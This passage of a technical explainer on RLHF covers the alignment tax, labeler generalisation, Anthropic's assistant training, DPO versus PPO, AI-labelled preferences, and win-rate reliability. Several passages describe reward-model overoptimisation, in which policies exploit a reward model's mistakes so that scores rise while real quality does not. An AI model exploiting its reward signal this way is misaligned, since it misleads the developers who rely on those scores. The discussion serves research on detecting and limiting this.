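Mixing in pretraining text, as PPO-ptx does, can also bring back untruthful answers. By the automatic TruthfulQA scores, the smallest model gave truthful and informative answers 52% of the time after plain PPO but only 29% after PPO-ptx. The automatic scores are too high for plain PPO, so the true difference is probably smaller, but human judges also found the smallest PPO-ptx model no better than GPT-3. When the team trained for longer, doubling the number of responses to 512,000, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and gradually fell slightly below.

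Most of this tax is harmless for a model that only writes summaries, since it won't be used for tasks such as translating French. The tax matters when summarisation is one of the model's many uses.

### Labelers who supplied no training data

A policy trained on 40 people's choices might please only them. To check, the researchers hired a second group who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original 40.

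As a second check, the team divided the training labelers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four and tested them on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The reward models predicted the choices of new labelers 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on. The drop of about 3 points suggests that most of what the models learned was not specific to individual labelers.

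Both checks show that the results carry over to similar people doing the same job. The second group came from the same companies as the first and was hardly more diverse, since its members agreed with one another more often than the original labelers did (77.3% against 72.6%). In a survey of 19 of the training labelers, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. They worked almost entirely in English.

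The choice of prompts narrowed the sample further, because they came from customers whom OpenAI had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees' contacts. As in 2020, most comparisons had only one labeler. Ouyang and colleagues accept these limits and describe their result as alignment to a particular group of labelers and researchers, not to human values in general.

### Anthropic's assistant

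A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic described a similar project in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained chat models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowd workers talked to a model and picked one of two possible replies at each turn. In some conversations they picked the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which the reward model then learned to score lower.

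Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used no demonstrations written by labelers. They also supervised their workers less closely than OpenAI did and found that workers agreed with them only about 63% of the time. They set β to 0.001, so a policy 100 nats from its starting point lost only 0.1 units of reward, and they thought the penalty might be unnecessary. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had found that removing it gave poor results. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's largest reward model had 52 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion at OpenAI, and Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models were harder to exploit.

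#### Reward and the square root of the divergence

Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, the reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. When training moves the policy a small distance from the starting model, the average reward rises in proportion to that distance, because the starting model was not optimised for this reward. The divergence is zero at the starting model and positive on either side, so it grows with the square of the distance. The reward therefore grows with the square root of the divergence.

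Suppose a model chooses between two words, the first with a reward of 1 and the second with a reward of 0. Moving their probabilities from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) raises the average reward by 0.1, at a divergence of 0.020 nats. Moving them from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.3) raises it by 0.2, twice as much, but the divergence is 0.082 nats, about four times as large.

That argument holds only for small changes, and a divergence of tens of nats is not obviously small. But the relation can hold further out. At the distance given earlier for normally distributed scores with standard deviation s, KL = s²/(2β²), the best policy gains s²/β in reward. Eliminating β gives

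gain in reward = s√(2 KL)

which is a straight line in √KL at any distance.

Policies of different sizes had roughly parallel lines when they shared a reward model, so developers might be able to use a short run with a small policy to predict how much reward a larger one will gain at a given divergence. Bai and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that a policy on the straight line is only choosing among things it could already do, and that leaving the line might be a sign of new behaviour.

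But the line describes the reward model's score rather than quality. To test the difference, the team split the comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. Crowd workers' preferences also did not match the gains that the reward model predicted. Gao and colleagues traced this gap later in 2022 with their gold scores.

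#### Comparisons from newer policies

Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly every week and collected comparisons of the newest policies' replies. To test whether this helped, they trained two 52-billion-parameter policies on about 44,000 comparisons each. One set came entirely from the starting model. The other was an equal mixture of comparisons from the starting model, best-of-N selection and trained policies. Crowd workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is some of the best evidence for collecting comparisons in rounds, because people supplied all the labels and the two datasets were the same size.

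#### Model size and the alignment tax

Anthropic found a large alignment tax in small models but not in large ones. After reinforcement learning, the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better than before on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning when the prompt contained no examples, and about as well when it did. TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, was the exception. Among models first trained on Python code, preference training likewise made the small ones worse at programming and the large ones modestly better, though giving the largest code model a good prompt worked slightly better than preference training.

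This seems to conflict with the InstructGPT results, in which even a 175-billion-parameter model did worse on some tests after training. The choice of tests may partly explain the difference, since the largest InstructGPT losses were in translation and in questions about a passage, which Bai and colleagues did not include in their main comparison. However, even on HellaSwag, which both teams used, plain PPO lowered the 175-billion-parameter model's score, while preference training raised the scores of Anthropic's larger models. The projects also differed in their supervised training, their reward models and the wording of their tests, and neither isolated the cause. A large model is therefore not guaranteed to avoid the alignment tax.

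Anthropic's small models may also have been at a disadvantage because the reward models were trained on little text like theirs. Nearly all the comparisons were between replies from 52-billion-parameter models.

Anthropic trained reward models on the 2020 summary comparisons, on its own chat comparisons, and on both together. The large models trained on both were as accurate on each kind of data as models trained on that kind alone. A developer could therefore use a single reward model for summaries and conversation, although Anthropic did not test this by training a summarising policy against one.

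### Later work on the tax

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) confirmed that the loss can be large in a small open model, OpenLLaMA-3B, which became markedly worse at standard language tasks after RLHF. Methods that prevented this forgetting also tended to reduce the gain in preference.

A surprisingly simple method, averaging each of the model's weights before and after RLHF, gave the best compromise. If a weight was 0.20 before and 0.30 after, an equal average sets it to 0.25. Developers can vary the proportion to keep more of the old skills or more of the new behaviour. The researchers then improved the method by using different proportions for different layers. Averaging is much easier to try than PPO-ptx because it needs no pretraining data and can be done after training. It may not work as well for a model the size of GPT-3.

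Researchers were still looking for better remedies for the alignment tax in 2026. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) treats the tax as a network forgetting old skills while it learns new ones. It proposes orthogonal gradient projection, which removes the part of each update that would interfere with what the network already knows.

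## Replacing the reward model, the reinforcement learning or the human labels

The full procedure requires thousands of human comparisons, a reward model and a reinforcement-learning run that keeps four networks in memory. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Other projects keep the reward model and reinforcement learning but have a language model make the comparisons instead of people.

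### From the best policy to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty:

π*(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a given policy would be the best one:

r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

Nobody can calculate Z(x), but it is the same for both summaries in a comparison, so it cancels from the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model. Putting the policy π in place of π* leaves a loss that a program can calculate:

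loss = −log σ(β ln[π(preferred|x)/π_SFT(preferred|x)] − β ln[π(rejected|x)/π_SFT(rejected|x)])

This is the reward model's loss with β times a log ratio as the score. The term β ln Z(x) depends only on the text, like the function f(x) that comparisons cannot determine, so dropping it loses no information that the labelers' choices could provide.

Suppose β is 0.1 and a labeler prefers one summary of the beach post to another. The table shows the supervised model and two policies that training might produce.

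| Model | Log probability, preferred | Log probability, rejected | Reward gap | Predicted preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | −40 | −38 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Policy A | −37 | −40 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 |
| Policy B | −42 | −45 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 |

The supervised model gives the rejected summary a higher probability, but its reward gap is zero because both log ratios are zero. In policy A, the preferred summary's log probability is 3 higher than under the supervised model and the other's is 2 lower, so the gap is 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5. The next update raises the preferred summary's log probability relative to the other's, with a gradient weight of β × (1 − 0.62), or about 0.04.

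DPO needs much less compute and memory than PPO. The summaries it trains on don't change during training, so the program can calculate the supervised model's log probabilities once and store them. After that, it only has to keep the policy in memory.

### The first test on Reddit posts

Rafailov and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on the 2020 summary comparisons and had GPT-4 choose between each generated summary and the reference summary. When each policy generated the most probable token at every step, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. PPO's win rate fell more than DPO's when the policies sampled tokens instead. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO beat the reference highlights 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

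The researchers then compared GPT-4's judgements with people's. In direct comparisons with PPO's summaries, people chose DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose them 47% of the time when the prompt asked only for the better summary, and 54% when it also asked for concision. With the first prompt, GPT-4 chose long, repetitive summaries more often than people did, so the researchers used the second for their main results.

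GPT-4 agreed with individual people 67% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (65%). This suggests that its judgements are reliable on average, but a few words in the prompt still changed which method won.

### What DPO gives up

Policies A and B have the same loss because the loss depends only on the difference between the two summaries' changes in log-probability from the supervised model. Yet policy B is less likely than the supervised model to write either summary, and its probability of writing the preferred one is only e⁻², or about 14%, of the supervised model's. This can happen because two summaries of one post share many words and phrases, so an update that makes the rejected summary less probable can also make the preferred one less probable.

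The lost probability has to go to other summaries, and the comparisons may not include those. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. If the data compare only two of them, a policy can minimise the loss by never giving the rejected answer. The loss is the same whether the policy then gives the preferred answer 99% of the time or 1% of the time, with the untested answer making up the rest. In PPO, the policy would write the untested answer during training, and the reward model would score it.

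PPO's KL penalty applies to the summaries the policy generates during training, whereas DPO calculates log ratios only for the summaries in its dataset. In TL;DR experiments, *Beyond RLHF* (2025) found that a method with a KL penalty on freshly generated samples kept the model much closer to its starting point than DPO did.

It is still surprising that a reward model can help, since it learns from the same comparisons as DPO and cannot add information about people's preferences. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that DPO and training with a reward model produce the same policy under ideal conditions, which include perfect optimisation and a reward model that can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy's log ratios.

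To find out why practice differs, they ran controlled tests on TL;DR with the DPO loss in every run. The offline version trained on the existing comparisons. In the online version, the model being trained wrote new summaries and a reward model chose between them. The reward model started from the same supervised model and was trained on the same comparisons. The online version did better, so PPO's advantage cannot come only from its different loss.

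Swamy and colleagues think the reason is that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one, so a limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn a good reward model but not a good policy. In their account, reinforcement learning helps by narrowing the search to policies that score well under the reward model. They don't claim to have proven this explanation, only that it has the least evidence against it.

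An earlier Google DeepMind study, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), supports part of this account. Its offline policies were better than its online policies at telling preferred responses from rejected ones, but worse at writing responses. Neither the quality of the offline data nor its coverage of possible responses could explain the gap by itself. A developer who tests a DPO policy only on held-out pairs could therefore overestimate the quality of its summaries.

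### Why comparisons of PPO and DPO disagree

*REBEL* (2024) proposes another reinforcement-learning method and uses PPO and DPO as baselines, so there was no obvious reason to favour either. It trained Pythia models on TL;DR and used GPT-4 to compare 600 summaries with the references. Iterative DPO in the table applies the DPO loss to newly generated summaries, and a reward model chooses between them.

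| Model size | Supervised | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 24.9% | 42.7% | 47.2% | 51.7% |
| 2.8B | 28.2% | 53.7% | 63.1% | 67.4% |
| 6.9B | 45.2% | 68.4% | – | 77.6% |

PPO did better than DPO at every model size. Fresh summaries alone closed half the gap at 1.4 billion parameters and about two thirds of it at 2.8 billion. The 6.9-billion-parameter row is less reliable because its PPO figure comes from Huang and colleagues, who used GPT-3.5 as their judge.

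The 2.8-billion-parameter DPO policy was 64 nats from the supervised model, against 27 for PPO. The two policies had almost the same average reward score (2.40 and 2.37), but GPT-4 preferred PPO's summaries far more often. This resembles overoptimisation, although DPO never used that reward model. But drift can't be the whole explanation, because PPO still won by 9 points when the two 1.4-billion-parameter policies were both about 29 nats from their starting point.

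Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, also found that PPO outperformed DPO in all their tests, which ranged from dialogue to code generation. They identified the settings PPO needs to perform well and suggested that DPO has fundamental limitations. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* reports a smaller advantage for PPO on Anthropic's chat comparisons, where GPT-4 chose PPO's answer 42% of the time, DPO's 30%, and neither 28%.

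Song and colleagues found the reverse for summaries of news, reports, medical papers and conversations. Before preference training, the summaries averaged 0.632 across scores for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. Training with DPO raised that average to 0.735, whereas training with PPO instead lowered it slightly, to 0.619. They blame the drop on the reward model, an 8-billion-parameter network that had to turn ratings of several qualities into one number.

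Another possible explanation is that each training pair contained a good summary and a clearly worse one. PPO needs a reward model that can rank several similar summaries by the policy, and a reward model could learn to separate the training pairs without learning to do this. DPO trained on good summaries from models stronger than the policy. In the TL;DR data, most summaries came from the small supervised models of 2020, so DPO had fewer good examples to learn from.

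PPO is also easy to run badly. Rafailov and colleagues reported a 57% win rate for a 6-billion-parameter PPO policy, while the 2.8-billion-parameter PPO policy in *REBEL* reached 67% against the same kind of reference summaries. This makes it plausible that the 6-billion-parameter baseline was weak, but doesn't prove it, because the prompts and starting models differed.

Overall, the evidence on TL;DR favours PPO when the reward model is good and the run is well tuned. DPO is still the sensible first experiment for a team that already has comparisons, because it takes little more work than supervised training. If the reward model passes its checks on the policy's own summaries, iterative DPO is a quick way to find out whether fresh samples help before the team attempts PPO.

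A still simpler alternative is to train the model to imitate the highest-rated summary of each document, though a single good example doesn't show it which faults to avoid. When Song and colleagues tried this with the same feedback, faithfulness rose less than half as much as with DPO, and the model copied much more from its sources.

### Comparisons written by a language model

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) kept the reward model and reinforcement learning but replaced the human choices with those of PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. They gave the model the pairs of summaries that OpenAI's labellers had compared. The model first explained which summary was better, then gave a probability for each choice. Language models can favour a summary because of its position, so the researchers asked again with the order reversed and averaged the probabilities. If the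 model gave summary A 70% in one order and 50% in the other, the label was 60%.

If a model gives summary A a 60% chance of being the better one, and that figure is used as the label, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With a single human choice as the label, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened. But the 60% is one model's uncertainty, which may differ from the share of people who would choose A.

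The researchers then trained two policies that differed only in who had supplied the labels. People ranked the resulting summaries.

| Comparison | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the supervised model's summaries | 73% | 71% |
| Preferred to the reference summaries | 80% | 79% |
| Preferred in direct comparison | 50% | 50% |

Both policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised model, but still beat it after a correction for length. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Training on both kinds of label did no better than training on human labels alone.

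This is strong evidence for TL;DR because people made the final judgements. It may slightly understate the value of human labels, since the final judges were presumably not the 2020 labellers and may have had different standards. The policy trained on AI labels also relied on the earlier project's pairs of summaries.

PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human choices 78% of the time. Lee and colleagues compared this with the 73% to 77% agreement among people in 2020, but they had kept only comparisons in which the human labeler was confident. Those are easier to judge, so the figures don't show that the model matched a person. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not help, and agreement fell to 70% with eight examples.

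Smaller versions of PaLM 2 were worse labellers: the middle size agreed with the human labels 74% of the time and the smallest 63%. But a policy trained on the smallest model's labels still beat the supervised model 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% with the largest. The reward model had probably averaged out many of the labelling errors, though it cannot do this for errors the labeller makes consistently. The researchers noticed that several summaries from the AI-labelled policy ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post asked no such question. The policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the poster's age. A blind check of 70 posts found no significant difference between the two policies' summaries in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

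The reward model can also be removed. In another version, the smallest PaLM 2 rated each summary from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and this rating was used as the reward. People preferred the resulting policy to the supervised model 74% of the time, and to a policy trained with a reward model fitted to the same labeler's choices 60% of the time. Direct ratings avoid the problem of a reward model becoming outdated as the policy changes. However, the language model has to rate every summary during training, and the policy can still exploit mistakes in the ratings.

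Song and colleagues provide evidence from human evaluation that detailed AI feedback also works with DPO. Crowd workers checked 70 summaries from each model. After training on the most detailed feedback, faithfulness rose from 0.902 to 0.980 and conciseness from 0.784 to 0.959. After training on the weakest feedback, faithfulness fell to 0.868. Most of the improvement in the automatic scores came from the first 13,000 pairs, and the gains had nearly levelled off by 46,000.

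### TL;DR as a test bed

Researchers still use TL;DR to test new training methods because the texts are short and the 2020 comparisons are public. *Beyond RLHF* uses a now-standard design with Pythia models, 600 test posts and GPT-4 as judge. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses the dataset to test whether a weak model's comparisons can replace human ones.

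Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, test a way to correct a summarisation policy after training. Their method finds the comparisons most responsible for a bad summary, reverses their effect on the reward model and trains the policy a little further. They used GPT-4 and an open reward model to measure how often summaries beat the supervised model's. The table includes ReMax, a reinforcement-learning method without a value network.

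| Method | Pythia 2.8B, reward model | Pythia 2.8B, GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B, reward model | Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65.8% | 70.4% | 63.6% | 68.4% |
| ReMax | 62.7% | 71.2% | 69.6% | 67.9% |
| PPO with repair | 76.8% | 79.2% | 75.2% | 72.5% |
| ReMax with repair | 75.6% | 80.4% | 77.4% | 78.1% |

The repair helped in every case, but the judges ranked PPO and ReMax in opposite orders for both models. GPT-4's results for the two methods differ by less than one point, which is too little to mean much. The reward model put ReMax 6 points ahead on Llama 2, but GPT-4's results did not confirm this. The reward model is also the less independent judge of the repair, because the researchers had used it to pick out the bad summaries.

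Comparing scores across papers is riskier still, as the published results for PPO show.

| Source | Policy size | Compared with | Judge | PPO preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 6.7B | References | Trained labelers | About 70% |
| Rafailov and colleagues | 6B | References | GPT-4 | 57% |
| *REBEL* | 2.8B | References | GPT-4 | 67% |
| Huang and colleagues, best run | 6.9B | References | GPT-3.5 | Nearly 80% |
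| Liu and colleagues | 2.8B | Supervised model | GPT-4 | 70% |

Converting the results to a common opponent doesn't solve the problem. In *REBEL*, the 2.8-billion-parameter supervised model beat the references 28.2% of the time, and the PPO policy beat them 67.4% of the time. If GPT-4's choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, PPO would beat the supervised model about 84% of the time. Liu and colleagues measured 70% for the same comparison, using a Pythia model of the same size and GPT-4 as judge. Their supervised model, PPO run and judge prompt all differed from those in *REBEL*, and any of these differences could account for the gap.

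A win rate is therefore useful mainly for comparing methods within one experiment. Even then, a win rate from 600 comparisons has a standard error of about 2 points, so a lead of 2 or 3 points needs repeated runs or more posts to support it.

### What current recipes retain

Swamy and colleagues report that the most capable models of 2023 and 2024 were almost always trained in the same two stages, first fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning on the policy's own outputs. *Nemotron-Cascade*, a recipe published in 2025, still trains its chat policy against a learned reward model. The Bradley-Terry loss remains the standard way to fit a reward model, and the policy usually starts from a supervised model.

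The policy update has changed more, with RLOO or GRPO often replacing PPO. When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and code, it often replaces the reward model, and some developers also drop the KL penalty. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 therefore still use reinforcement learning on fresh outputs but rely much less on human comparisons. A summary has no single correct answer to check against, so developers of summarisation models still need a learned reward or a language model as judge.

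Public recipes since 2022 reveal least about the labelers, so outsiders can't tell how much of the close supervision of 2020 survives.
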